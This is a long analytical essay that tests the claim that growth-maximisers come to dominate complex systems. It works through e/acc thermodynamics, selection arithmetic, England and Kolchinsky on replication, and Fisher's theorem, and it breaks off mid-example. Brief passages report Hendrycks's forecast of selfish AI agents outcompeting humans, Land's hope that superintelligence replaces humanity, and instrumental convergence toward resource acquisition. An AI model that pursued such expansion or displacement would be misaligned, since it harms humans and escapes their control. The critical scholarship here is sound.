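# Do complex systems converge on maximal growth? The argument and its critics

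## What is the claim that complex systems converge on maximal growth?

The convergence claim is that whatever maximises growth comes to dominate complex systems, wherever those systems start. The systems can be populations of bacteria, national economies or, in recent versions, populations of AI programs. In all of them, some arrangements of matter and information, called growth-maximising configurations, increase their own amount, or the resources they control, as fast as conditions allow. If the claim is right, most of the world will eventually consist of such configurations, whether or not anybody wanted that.

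People who accept the claim disagree sharply about whether to welcome it. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, welcomes it. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, according to the programme notes for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a Manifold podcast interview with him. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in his newsletter, describes the movement's aim as following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and professes no special loyalty to biological life. It credits the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the accelerationism of the 1990s. Land goes further than most of his readers. He thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to ending the human species and replacing it with an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture Today's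 *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), an unfriendly summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê.

Others give much the same forecast as a warning. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that unchecked evolution might weed out much of what people value. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the worry its popular name, Moloch, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes how competition can strip away every value that doesn't help anyone compete. Dan Hendrycks applied the Darwinian version to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects selfish agents to spread, by which he means agents with no motivation to cooperate with humans, but such agents needn't maximise growth.

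The same picture inspires both hope and dread, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of it. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, an essay on the Trump administration's campaign against the federal bureaucracy, finds claims about a world remade by machine logic almost everywhere, from people who fear it, people who celebrate it and people who do both. The essay criticizes such forecasts for relying on "feral thought experiments" instead of history and social science. This criticism is partly fair, but a thought experiment can still be valid, and this one has enough structure that its parts can be checked one at a time.

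### The basic terms

A replicator is anything that leaves copies at a rate that depends partly on its own features. Genes, computer viruses, and business practices that firms imitate are all replicators. Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants in a given environment. The same gene for antibiotic resistance can raise a bacterium's fitness in a hospital and lower it in a pond.

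Selection is the change in a population's make-up that results when some types multiply or survive more than others, whether or not they are biological. Hendrycks argues that it follows wherever three conditions hold: the members of a population vary, later members retain features of earlier ones, and the variants differ in fitness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which relies heavily on his paper, finds that AI systems meet all three. The convergence claim doesn't need the much more ambitious premise that Gómez-Emilsson uses, universal Darwinism, which holds that natural selection works at every level of organisation from the quantum foam upwards.

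Optimisation is a search that picks options by how well they score on some measure. Unlike selection, it can look ahead. An engineer can accept a bad prototype because she expects it to lead to a good machine, but a lineage that does badly now may die out before any later benefit arrives. Alexander himself later stressed this in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where he argues that weaker selection for fitness can produce a fitter animal, and that the best results come somewhere between total competition and none. So "maximal growth" is ambiguous. It can mean the growth of the fastest type now present, which is all that selection among existing types delivers, or the fastest growth that any possible type could achieve.

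The words "wherever those systems start" mean that the convergence claim is about an attractor, which is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim. Showing that one economy or one species happened to grow would therefore not be enough to establish the claim.

Two further terms apply only to agents. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A medical charity wants cures as a final goal and donations as an instrumental one. Growth could be either. Gómez-Emilsson (2017) describes an extreme case in *The Universal Plot*, the "pure replicator", which is an intelligence that puts all its energy and resources into surviving and reproducing and is indifferent to how good or bad its own experience,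 or anyone else's, feels. He writes that genes presumably fit that description already, while human minds do not.

### Four routes to the same conclusion

Arguments for convergence come by four routes, which people often run together.

One argument for the claim starts from physics. It holds that matter in a flow of free energy (energy that can still do work) tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. The e/acc notes make a very strong version of this argument, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to do so. If that were established, growth would be the likely outcome wherever matter has a supply of free energy, even without genes or markets.

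The selection route requires replicators that differ in fitness, but no new physics. Replicators that copy themselves faster become a larger part of the population, even if nothing in the population wants growth or anything else.

Competition between firms and states works differently, because a firm can change its ways without dying or leaving offspring. When a rival expands, it can expand too. If it holds back, the rival buys it, undersells it or, in the case of states, invades. In a passage of his essay reproduced on the discussion forum LessWrong, Alexander describes the general process, in which competitors who sacrifice some other value for an edge prosper and those who refuse go under, until nothing is left to sacrifice. Hendrycks expects this of AI, with companies and countries that hesitate to hand over decisions to AI losing out to those that don't. But competition rewards an edge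 over rivals, which doesn't always mean growth. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on Moloch gives the example of scientists who spend ever more hours on grant applications while the total funding stays the same.

The agent route doesn't require rivals. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. Whether an agent aims to cure diseases or prove theorems, it can't do so once it stops functioning, and it can usually do more with extra energy and equipment. A single sufficiently capable AI might therefore expand.

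Keeping the routes apart matters because one can fail without the others failing. The e/acc notes move from thermodynamics to evolution to free markets within a page or so, as if each step were a special case of the one before, which it is not. A flaw in the physics would not affect the selection route, and a good proof about rational agents would not apply to bacteria. Evidence that firms expand under competition is not evidence that the universe tends toward expansion.

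### The arithmetic

Much of the claim's appeal comes from a sum that anyone can check. Take two types, one growing at 3% a year and the other at 2%, and let the faster type start with only 1% of the total. The ratio of the faster to the slower begins at 1 to 99 and multiplies every year by 1.03/1.02, which is about 1.0098. To reach half of the total, the faster type needs that ratio to grow 99-fold, so the time required is

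years = ln 99 / (ln 1.03 − ln 1.02) ≈ 4.595 / 0.00976 ≈ 471.

Another 99-fold increase takes it to 99%, after about 942 years.

| Year | Faster type (units) | Slower type (units) | Faster type's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 100 | 19 | 717 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 369 | 5,196 | 6.6% |
| 471 | 1.11 million | 1.11 million | 50% |
| 942 | 1.24 trillion | 12.5 billion | 99% |

An observer would see very little change for two centuries, and then the faster type would take over fairly quickly. The starting share hardly matters. A faster type that began as one part in a million would reach half after about 1,416 years. That is only three times as long as before, from a start ten thousand times smaller, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the initial disadvantage. The faster type's victory looks like an attractor because any starting share above zero leads to it.

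A wider gap in growth rates lets the faster-growing system dominate sooner. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast episode about the economy after artificial general intelligence, reports an estimate that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double roughly every year, and it holds that competition makes low-growth restraint unstable. If such an economy starts with 1% of the combined total and its rival doubles every two years, it has half of the total after about 13 years and 99% after about 27.

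### How strong a conclusion the sum supports

The convergence claim has three versions. The weakest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that many systems contain things that expand and often benefit from expanding. A stronger version is that things that grow come to make up most of a system, and the strongest is that they displace everything else.

The table supports only the claim that the faster-growing type comes to hold a majority share. By year 942 the slower type's share has fallen to 1% of the total, yet it is about 126 million times larger than when it began. A slow-growing culture in that position would have lost only its influence over the whole. People who fear that competition will destroy human values must also show that the winners take what the losers have.

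In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. The confiscation doesn't change their shares, but the lower interest rate steadily reduces the 2% depositor's share, and because the total is limited, his balance falls too. Since a penny can't be split, he eventually has nothing. If they began with equal deposits, this would take about 190,000 years, a short time in geological terms. The limit on combined funds represents the finite food and shelter of any real environment.

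Hardin summarized this principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and attached conditions that its admirers tend to omit. The two populations must not interbreed, and they must share the same territory and the same niche, meaning they live in the same way off the same things. If one population then multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually goes extinct. Hardin thought there was always some difference in their rates, because no two natural processes are exactly equal.

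Hardin admitted that no observation could refute the principle. When two similar species go on living together, the ecologist concludes that their niches must differ and keeps looking for the difference. Hardin defended this practice by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody tests in isolation either. The convergence claim is at even greater risk of being unfalsifiable. "Whatever grows fastest will make up most of the world" is close to true by definition if one waits to see what makes up most of the world and then calls it the fastest grower. To have content, the claim has to specify in advance which features will win, which is hard even for two species in a closed container. Hardin cites experiments that Thomas Park ran for more than a decade, in which he kept two species of flour beetle together in such containers. One species always eliminated the other, but under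 some fixed conditions the winner varied.

### What has to hold for the sum to work

The two-type calculation depends on the assumptions that both growth rates stay constant, copying is faithful, the types do not interact, growth has no ceiling, and nobody outside the system intervenes.

The argument relies heavily on growth rates being constant. Suppose the faster type still averages 3%, but gains 23% one year and loses 17% the next. Over two years it multiplies by 1.23 × 0.83, or about 1.021, while the slower type, growing at a steady 2%, multiplies by 1.040, so the type with the higher average growth falls behind. Long-run success depends on compound growth, and a strategy that accepts bad years in order to grow faster in good ones can easily have less of it.

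Copying errors can be just as damaging. If one in 200 of the faster type's new and surviving members turns out each year to be of the slower type, the faster type's share levels off at about 48.5% and never reaches a majority. If more than one in 103 does, the share falls towards zero, because the losses outweigh the whole advantage. The smaller the advantage, the more exact the copying has to be to preserve it. For organisms, the accuracy of copying depends on mutation, and for AI systems that design their successors, it depends on whether a successor keeps its designer's goals.

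Interaction between the types can speed up the faster type's takeover or prevent it. The faster type may attack the slower and take over in less than 942 years, or it may live off the slower type, as a parasite does, and be unable to outgrow it for long. Growth can also slow as a type spreads. If the faster type grows at 3% while rare but slows steadily to 1% as it spreads to the whole population, its rate equals the slower type's 2% when it makes up half of the total, and the two coexist indefinitely. Hardin quotes the ecologist A. J. Nicholson as making this point, that for species to coexist stably, each needs some advantage over the others in one of the factors that limit it.

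At 3% a year, the faster type multiplies more than a trillionfold in 942 years, so any real system is likely to reach a limit long before then. The outcome after that depends on turnover. Hardin's bank keeps confiscating money, so the depositors' shares keep changing after the total stops growing, and the depositor whose money grows more slowly is ruined. Without turnover, the shares stay as they were when the system reached its limit. If room ran out in year 200, and nothing died or changed hands afterwards, the faster type's share would stay under 7% permanently.

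The absence of outside control is the assumption that people can do most to change. Hardin observed that competitors who doubt they will win form cartels or bring out slightly different products, and that societies pass laws against monopoly to stop competition from reaching its natural end. In the two-type sum, an authority could keep the two types' shares constant by removing one part in 103 of the faster type each year, which is under 1%. But it would have to reach every member of the faster type, including those that had moved away to avoid removal, and continue for as long as the growth rates differed.

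## Do the laws of thermodynamics favour matter that grows and uses more energy?

The argument from physics starts with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings practically never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of atoms are compatible with what an observer can see. As entropy rises, free energy runs out. A car can run on petrol but not on the warm exhaust gas that the petrol turns into. Physicists call this loss dissipation. Nobody disputes that living things dissipate a lot of free energy, but there is a dispute over whether physics favours certain arrangements of matter because they dissipate a lot.

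### Verdon's derivation

Verdon set out the argument in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb that energy well. Verdon traces this proposal to a theorem about fluctuations, which he credits to the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. Based on this theorem, he claims that the universe exponentially favours matter that captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

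Two consumers of free energy use it up faster than one, so on this view thermodynamics explains why life replicates and evolves. Intelligence is a further refinement that lets organisms spot useful patterns and so acquire more resources.

In a mid-2026 interview with Manifold, Verdon argued that whatever maximises its own persistence thereby maximises the free energy it accrues. He cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes living things as systems that try to avoid surprise. Verdon called progress inevitable because of its link to the second law. He also said he was trying to generalise Darwinian selection to all matter, and that he and people from Friston's circle were preparing papers on the framework.

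The two versions aren't the same. The 2022 argument has a theorem behind it, and the word "exponentially" comes from there.

### What Crooks' theorem compares

Crooks published his result in 1999. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature, and it relates the probability of any sequence of events to the probability of the same sequence in reverse:

probability of the forward path / probability of the reverse path = e^(entropy produced)

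Entropy here is measured in units of Boltzmann's constant, which makes it a pure number. A process that produces 10 units is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its exact reverse. Breaking an egg produces so many units that nobody will ever see a broken egg reassemble.

This ratio compares a process with its own reverse, whereas Verdon needs to compare two different futures. A little algebra leads from one to the other. Suppose that matter in state A can turn into either B or C. Apply the theorem to each change and divide:

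P(A→B) / P(A→C) = e^(S_B − S_C) × P(B→A) / P(C→A)

Here S_B and S_C are the entropy produced on the way to B and to C. The exponential factor favours the future that produces more entropy, so Verdon's claim has a basis. But the last factor, which compares how easily B and C revert to A, can be just as large and can favour the other future. If the change to B produces 20 more units of entropy than the change to C, B gains a factor of about 485 million. If B is also 72 billion times less likely than C to revert to A, then C is the likelier future by a factor of about 148.

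Nobody can calculate the chance of reversal for anything as complicated as a forest or an economy. England's own version for large systems has further terms, including one for the difference in energy between the outcomes, and it involves averages that a few rare paths can dominate. He derives only that dissipation favours an outcome when everything else is equal, a condition missing from Verdon's notes.

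Dissipative adaptation describes what may happen when the other terms are favourable. Suppose light or a vibrating plate keeps pushing a clump of molecules. Now and then the clump absorbs a burst of energy, changes shape and releases the energy as heat. Once the heat is gone, the change is hard to undo. After many such changes, the clump may have drifted into a shape that looks well suited to absorbing energy from that source.

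Even then, the exponential factor concerns energy that the matter dissipated in reaching its present state, so it doesn't imply that the matter will go on absorbing energy. England made this point himself in a 2015 article on dissipative adaptation. He gave the example of a goblet that resonates to a sound and absorbs energy very well until it shatters into shards that no longer do so. He also warned against assuming that dissipation always increases over time.

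### England's bound on self-replication

England had earlier worked out a result about things that copy themselves, which looks closer to what Verdon needs. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, considered a population in which each replicator makes copies at rate g and falls apart at rate δ, where falling apart means turning back into exactly the materials it came from. In a short interval a given replicator produces a copy with a probability proportional to g, and a new copy reverts with a probability proportional to δ. Putting these two probabilities into a generalised form of Crooks' relation gives

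entropy produced per copying ≥ ln(g/δ)

A replicator that copies itself a thousand times for every time it reverts must therefore produce at least ln 1,000 (about 6.9) units of entropy with each copy.

England applied the bound to a self-replicating RNA molecule that doubles every hour and, by his estimate, takes about four years to decay. Under the bound, copying must give off at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction yields about 10. DNA takes about 30 million years to decay, so the same reaction would have to give off at least 16, which is more than it can supply. DNA therefore could not copy itself this way at this speed, which England found intriguing given the theory that early life used RNA.

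His best-known example is the bacterium *E. coli*. He needed the probability that a newly formed cell turns back into food, which no experiment could measure. He reasoned that this must be less likely than all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together, breaking spontaneously within one 20-minute division. A single bond lasts about 600 years in water. This gave him a minimum of about 42 units of entropy per bond, while a dividing cell gives off about 220, less than six times the minimum. The estimate depends on how one models the disintegration. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the preprint of the same paper, England (2012) had arrived at less than three times the minimum.

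England's inequality sets a lower bound on dissipation, but it doesn't imply that dissipating more is an advantage. Similarly, a flight from London to Sydney requires some minimum amount of fuel, but the aircraft that uses the most doesn't necessarily arrive first, because the extra fuel may be wasted. A reader could infer from MIT News's report that *E. coli* replicates "nearly as efficient[ly] as possible" that evolution has been pushing life towards a thermodynamic goal, but the inequality doesn't show this.

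England wrote that, of two replicators alike in durability and internal entropy, the one that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Greater dissipation raises the maximum possible growth rate, but the replicator may grow much more slowly than that. He thought thermodynamics would allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, and he expected the real limits to come from slow chemical steps, such as protein building by ribosomes.

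The bound constrains only the ratio of g to δ, so a replicator can grow faster without a higher minimum entropy production per copy. Suppose one replicator makes two copies a day and decays at a rate of one a day, while another makes 200 and decays at a rate of 100. The ratio is 2 for both, so both must produce at least 0.69 units of entropy per copy, but the second has a net growth rate a hundred times higher. England pointed this out himself, and suggested that one way for a replicator to succeed is to be simpler and more prone to fall apart.

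### Kolchinsky's objection

In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), other physicists rederive England's relation with deterministic dynamics instead of random ones. They add a similar relation that also holds for quantum systems, and find that either could be used in his discussion of biology. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, does not dispute the general relation but argues that it can't connect dissipation to the growth and decay rates that biologists care about.

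The difficulty is that England defines decay as the exact reversal of copying. If a molecule X copies itself by using up a raw material A, then X + A becomes 2X. The reverse reaction starts from 2X, so it takes a second replicator to turn the first back into raw material. Kolchinsky calls this "uncopying". Its rate rises with the square of the number of replicators, because two of them must meet. But in England's model, each replicator reverts at a fixed rate regardless of how many others there are.

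Letting a lone X turn directly back into A at a fixed rate would not fix the model. Kolchinsky shows that the opposite reaction, in which X forms from A without a parent, would then be at least as fast as copying, so X would not be a self-replicator in any useful sense.

He also extends England's bound to a population of any size n:

entropy produced per replicator ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

The right side grows without limit as n grows, but the left side depends on the replicator's chemistry and is finite. Since the inequality would have to hold for every population size, no real replicator could satisfy it. This is because adding a copy becomes thermodynamically harder as the solution fills with copies, so the balance between copying and uncopying has to shift, which is impossible if the rates per head are fixed.

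Many real things do multiply and decay at fixed rates per individual. They can do so because they decay into something other than what they were made from. A dead bacterium, for example, breaks down into waste rather than back into sugar and oxygen, through reactions unrelated to those that built it. Copying and decay are then independent processes, each with its own thermodynamics, and both can increase total entropy. No universal law relates the speed of one to the entropy that the other produces.

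England had foreseen part of this problem. He assumed that exact reversal is always slower than ordinary decay, so that ordinary decay rates could be used in place of reversal rates, which can't be measured. Kolchinsky replies that this isn't guaranteed, and his counterexample is England's own example, an RNA molecule. RNA decays when water breaks its backbone, which takes an estimated four years per link. Copying is reversed by a different reaction, with pyrophosphate, a by-product of the copying. When pyrophosphate is abundant, that reaction can take as little as a minute per link.

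For *E. coli* the assumption is probably true, but it makes the bound so low that it places almost no constraint on the cell. No one has ever seen a bacterium lose all its peptide bonds at once, but bacteria do die, at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that rate in the formula, a dividing cell must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, whereas it actually produces about 330 billion. The minimum is less than a cell dissipates by splitting one molecule of ATP, which powers most of its reactions.

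Kolchinsky's argument removes the most quantitative link between dissipation and biological growth, so anyone who wants to argue from the second law to replicators now needs another one. It does not refute dissipative adaptation, which concerns driven matter in general and doesn't need replicators. Kolchinsky also says he does not dispute the branch of physics that England used.

*Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) derives a different kind of bound, for replicators in an open system from which a flow keeps washing some of them out. It relates the free energy they dissipate to their fitness and the rate of that flow. According to the paper, this setting suits the study of evolution better than England's, because replicators that are all free to grow exponentially "do not experience selection". This is presumably the point Hardin's bank illustrated, that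 nothing gets displaced without turnover. Like England's, though, the bound is on the dissipation that replication requires.

### Maximum entropy production

Verdon's claim resembles an older idea in climate science, the principle of maximum entropy production. According to this principle, a system that can carry energy from hot places to cold ones in many ways will settle into the state that produces entropy fastest, given its constraints. Garth Paltridge, an Australian atmospheric physicist, made the principle well known in 1975 with a simple model of the Earth's climate.

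The heat flow that maximises entropy production depends on the constraints. Suppose that sunlight alone would leave the tropics 60 degrees warmer than the poles, and that each unit of heat the winds carry polewards narrows the gap by one degree. Entropy production is roughly proportional to the heat carried times the remaining gap. That product is zero with no wind, 500 at 10 units of heat (10 × 50), 900 at 30 units (30 × 30), and 500 again at 50 units (50 × 10). At 60 units the gap has vanished and entropy production is back to zero. The principle therefore predicts a flow of 30 units, half the flow that would close the gap.

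Predictions of this kind have been surprisingly accurate. Paltridge's model came close to the Earth's actual temperatures at different latitudes, although it contained almost nothing about how winds work. In *Titan, Mars and Earth* (2001), Ralph Lorenz and colleagues found that the same method gave about the right temperature difference between equator and pole on Saturn's moon Titan, where conventional estimates had implied hardly any.

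The simple version leaves out how fast a planet spins, though detailed climate models show that spin strongly affects how much heat the winds carry. A theoretical basis for the principle has also been hard to find. Roderick Dewar tried to derive it from information theory in the early 2000s, but in 2007 the physicists Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker reported an error that invalidated the derivation for systems far from equilibrium, which are the ones of interest here. Close to equilibrium, a theorem of Ilya Prigogine's predicts the opposite, that a system under fixed constraints settles into the steady state with the *least* entropy production. Maximum entropy production looks like a useful rule of thumb for some flows, but the second law doesn't imply it.

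Even if it were a law, it would do little to favour growth. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on dark soil or on a leaf, though the leaf first stores a small part of it as sugar. On a planetary scale, most of the entropy comes from absorbing sunlight and radiating it away as heat, which a planet can do without life. Lifeless Mercury intercepts about as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it is much smaller but much closer to the sun.

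### Black holes

The mismatch between life and entropy is far greater on the scale of the universe. In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver (2010) put the entropy of the supermassive black holes in the observable universe at about 10^104 units, compared with about 10^81 for all the stars. Living things contribute too little to appear in such a budget.

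A comparison by weight also shows that if thermodynamics favoured whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour dropping living things into black holes over growing them. On England's figures, a dividing *E. coli* cell with a dry mass of 0.3 picograms gives off heat that adds about 350 billion units of entropy, so growing a kilogram of dry bacteria produces about 10^27. Dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole three times as massive as the sun adds about 3 × 10^47, some 300 billion billion times as much, without any metabolism.

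A defender of Verdon can reply that the Earth cannot collapse into a black hole, and that life may still be the best dissipator among the options open to a warm, wet planet. That reply is fair and may be true in some places, but it gives up the universal claim. The options depend on the planet's chemistry, temperature and history, and if those determine the outcome, the prediction no longer comes from the second law. England's relations wouldn't apply to the universe as a whole in any case. They describe a system in contact with a heat bath, kept away from equilibrium by an outside force or by its starting conditions, and no known outside force supplies the universe with fresh free energy.

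In the interview, Verdon appeals to the "generalized" second law. Physicists normally use that name for the version Jacob Bekenstein proposed in the 1970s, which adds the entropy of black holes to that of ordinary matter. If he means that law, leaving out black holes is a serious omission.

### Maximum power and persistence

A better reply is that entropy was never the right quantity, since an explosion dissipates a lot of energy without building anything. Perhaps the systems that prevail are those that capture free energy and put it to use. Verdon now measures progress this way, favouring the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command.

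This idea goes back to the American mathematician Alfred Lotka. In *Contribution to the energetics of evolution* (1922), he argued that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things, because organisms that are better at capturing energy can use it to survive and multiply. He thought this would hold only while some available energy remained unused. Where the supply was limited and fully used, he expected selection to favour the organisms that used energy most economically.

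The ecologist Howard Odum turned this into the maximum power principle. Power here means useful work per unit of time, which is narrower than an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued in *Time's speed regulator* (1955) that natural systems tend to run at the efficiency that gives the most power, which is always below the maximum efficiency they could reach. For example, if a falling 10-kilogram weight lifts a lighter one over a pulley at a speed proportional to the difference between them, the work done per second is greatest when the lighter weight is 5 kilograms, and half the energy is wasted. Lifting 9.9 kilograms would waste very little energy but be very slow, while lifting 1 kilogram would be fast but do little useful work.

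A system at maximum power therefore dissipates more than a more efficient system but less than a wasteful one, so a rule that always favoured more dissipation would be wrong here. John DeLong (2008) re-examined published laboratory experiments in which two species competed and found that the maximum power principle predicted the outcomes. This is encouraging evidence for the principle in ecology, but it falls far short of establishing a law that covers firms and galaxies. The principle is also hard to apply outside the laboratory, because an observer who doesn't know all the constraints can explain any shortfall in power by assuming another constraint.

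The persistence argument in the Manifold interview is weaker. Some of the Earth's zircon crystals have lasted more than four billion years because they are hard and chemically inert, without accruing free energy. Organisms need a constant supply because they are fragile and have to keep repairing themselves. Capturing energy is therefore one way of persisting among several, and these crystals have lasted longer than any individual organism. Friston's work doesn't show that persistence requires capturing more energy. The "free energy" in his theory is a statistical quantity, roughly a measure of how badly a system predicts what will happen to it, and his systems *minimise* it. Verdon treats minimising it as going together with capturing more fuel. Sometimes it does, as when an animal learns where its food is, but a hibernating animal also avoids harmful surprises by using less energy.

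Lotka saw more clearly than most of his successors that the argument gets its force from natural selection. In *Natural selection as a physical principle* (1922), he observed that the laws of thermodynamics rule out certain events but do not determine which of the remaining ones will happen, and he used natural selection to fill that gap.

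## Does natural selection maximise growth?

Natural selection can supply the direction that Lotka found missing from thermodynamics only if it reliably pushes populations towards faster growth. Many biologists write as if it does. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* quotes ecology textbooks that assume selection maximises fitness, but reports that most population geneticists doubt the assumption can be justified. The geneticists have the better case, as some short algebra shows.

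### The Price equation

George Price published the algebra in 1970. It describes a population of several types. Each type makes up a share x of the population, leaves f offspring per member, and has a value z of some trait, such as body length. Its offspring have an average value z′, which may differ from z because copying is imperfect.

A type's offspring make up a share xf/f̄ of the next generation, where the bar means an average over the population. The next generation's average trait is therefore the sum of (xf/f̄)z′ over all the types. Subtracting the present average, which is the sum of xz, and rearranging the terms gives

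change in z̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + Σ (xf/f̄)(z′ − z)

The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the average difference between offspring and their parents. If longer fish leave more young, but all the young are a little shorter than their parents, the average length can fall even though selection favours length.

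The equation holds for anything that has parents and offspring, but this generality makes it poor at forecasting. *On mathematical theory of selection* points out that the equation is an identity. Today's covariance therefore gives the change over the next step only.

### Fisher's theorem and Verdon's use of it

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, had announced his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" forty years earlier. A simple version of it follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, Var(f). Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that without mutation the second term vanishes, which leaves

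change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄

Suppose half of a population leaves three offspring each and the other half leaves one each. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by 0.5, the variance divided by the mean. The faster type makes up three-quarters of the next generation, which does bring the mean to 2.5. The mean reaches 2.8 a generation later and keeps rising towards 3. It never falls, because a variance can't be negative.

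Copying errors can cancel selection's entire effect on the mean. If a third of the faster type's offspring are of the slower type, the two types are equally common again after one generation, and the mean stays at 2 indefinitely.

Price (1972) recalls in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, so its appeal to Verdon is easy to see. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon cites the theorem for the claim that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. He infers that a society should keep its variance high, that competitive markets do this better than central control, and that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing variance.

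Verdon is right that selection can do nothing with a population of identical firms. But the selection described by the theorem can only raise mean fitness to that of the best type already present. In the example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.36 as the slower type disappears, and the theorem includes no source of new variance. Variance also isn't valuable in itself. If every member left three offspring and someone replaced half of them with members that leave one, the variance would jump from 0 to 1. Average fitness would then rise for many generations, but only back towards 3, where it started. To defend markets on these grounds, he would need evidence that they produce better types, which the theorem doesn't provide.

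The theorem also has conditions. *On mathematical theory of selection* attributes to Fisher one statement of it that makes exceptions for mutation, migration, changes in the environment and random sampling. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) shows that mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness only in special cases, such as when each type's fitness is constant. If fitness depends on how common each type is, the variance still determines how quickly the population's make-up changes, but mean fitness can go up or down. Markets don't fit the constant-fitness case well, because a firm's profits depend heavily on what its competitors do.

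Fisher did not think that selection makes populations grow ever faster. In *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Frank (2011) writes that Fisher argued average growth must stay close to zero, since a population would otherwise overrun the world or die out. Selection constantly improves organisms, but their competitors improve too, and Fisher counted this as part of the "deterioration of the environment" that offsets the gain. He expected any surplus to go mainly into a steadily larger population. Organisms can therefore keep becoming better competitors for millions of years while their populations hardly grow.

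### Mutation and the survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent, a slow replicator can beat a fast one, which biologists call the survival of the flattest. The name comes from picturing every possible genome as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the land there. Mutation soon carries offspring off a tall, narrow peak, while offspring on a low, broad one mostly stay near the top.

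Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population living on a single peak. If the map has two dimensions, it is

growth per generation = peak height × 2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

Here ν is the mutation ratio, the square of a typical mutation's length divided by the square of the peak's width. A peak of height 2 with a ratio of 1 yields growth of about 0.76. A peak half as high but ten times as wide has a ratio of 0.01 and yields about 0.90, so its population gains about 18% on the other every generation. Both populations are shrinking, but doubling both heights would make both grow and leave the lower peak ahead. Halving both ratios instead would put the taller peak ahead, because it would yield 1.00 and the lower one 0.93.

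In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) found the effect in two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They let both adapt to the same hamster cells for about 100 generations and then estimated the fitness of 1,000 individual viruses from each. Population A contained the fastest replicators but also many very poor ones, while population B clustered around intermediate values. When the two competed from equal starting numbers, A won. The researchers then added a drug that causes mutations. B did better as the dose rose and won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre.

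Sanjuán and colleagues sequenced both populations after treatment to check whether B was simply better at keeping the drug out of its genome. B carried more mutations than A but suffered less from them. An average harmful mutation reduced B's fitness by about 6%, compared with about 44% for A.

A similar reversal occurs in viroids, which are tiny strands of RNA that infect plants. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which a fast but fragile viroid beat a slow, robust one under ordinary conditions and lost to it under ultraviolet light. The effect also extends to non-living systems. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved, which the paper interprets as survival of the flattest.

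The effect does seem to need very high mutation rates. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports simulated contests in which populations on steep peaks beat populations on flat ones in every case but one. The steep-peak population that lost was already close to the mutation rate at which it could no longer maintain itself.

Sexual reproduction can also prevent the fittest type from taking over, even when genes are copied perfectly. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because one copy protects against malaria and two copies cause sickle-cell disease. But on average only half the children of two single-copy parents have a single copy, so selection can't produce a population made up entirely of the fittest type. Birch also cites a model that the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1964, with two interacting sets of genes,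 in which mean fitness falls over time.

### Interaction

In all the examples so far except Moran's, selection raises the average or leaves it unchanged. But selection can easily lower it when one individual succeeds at another's expense. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none.

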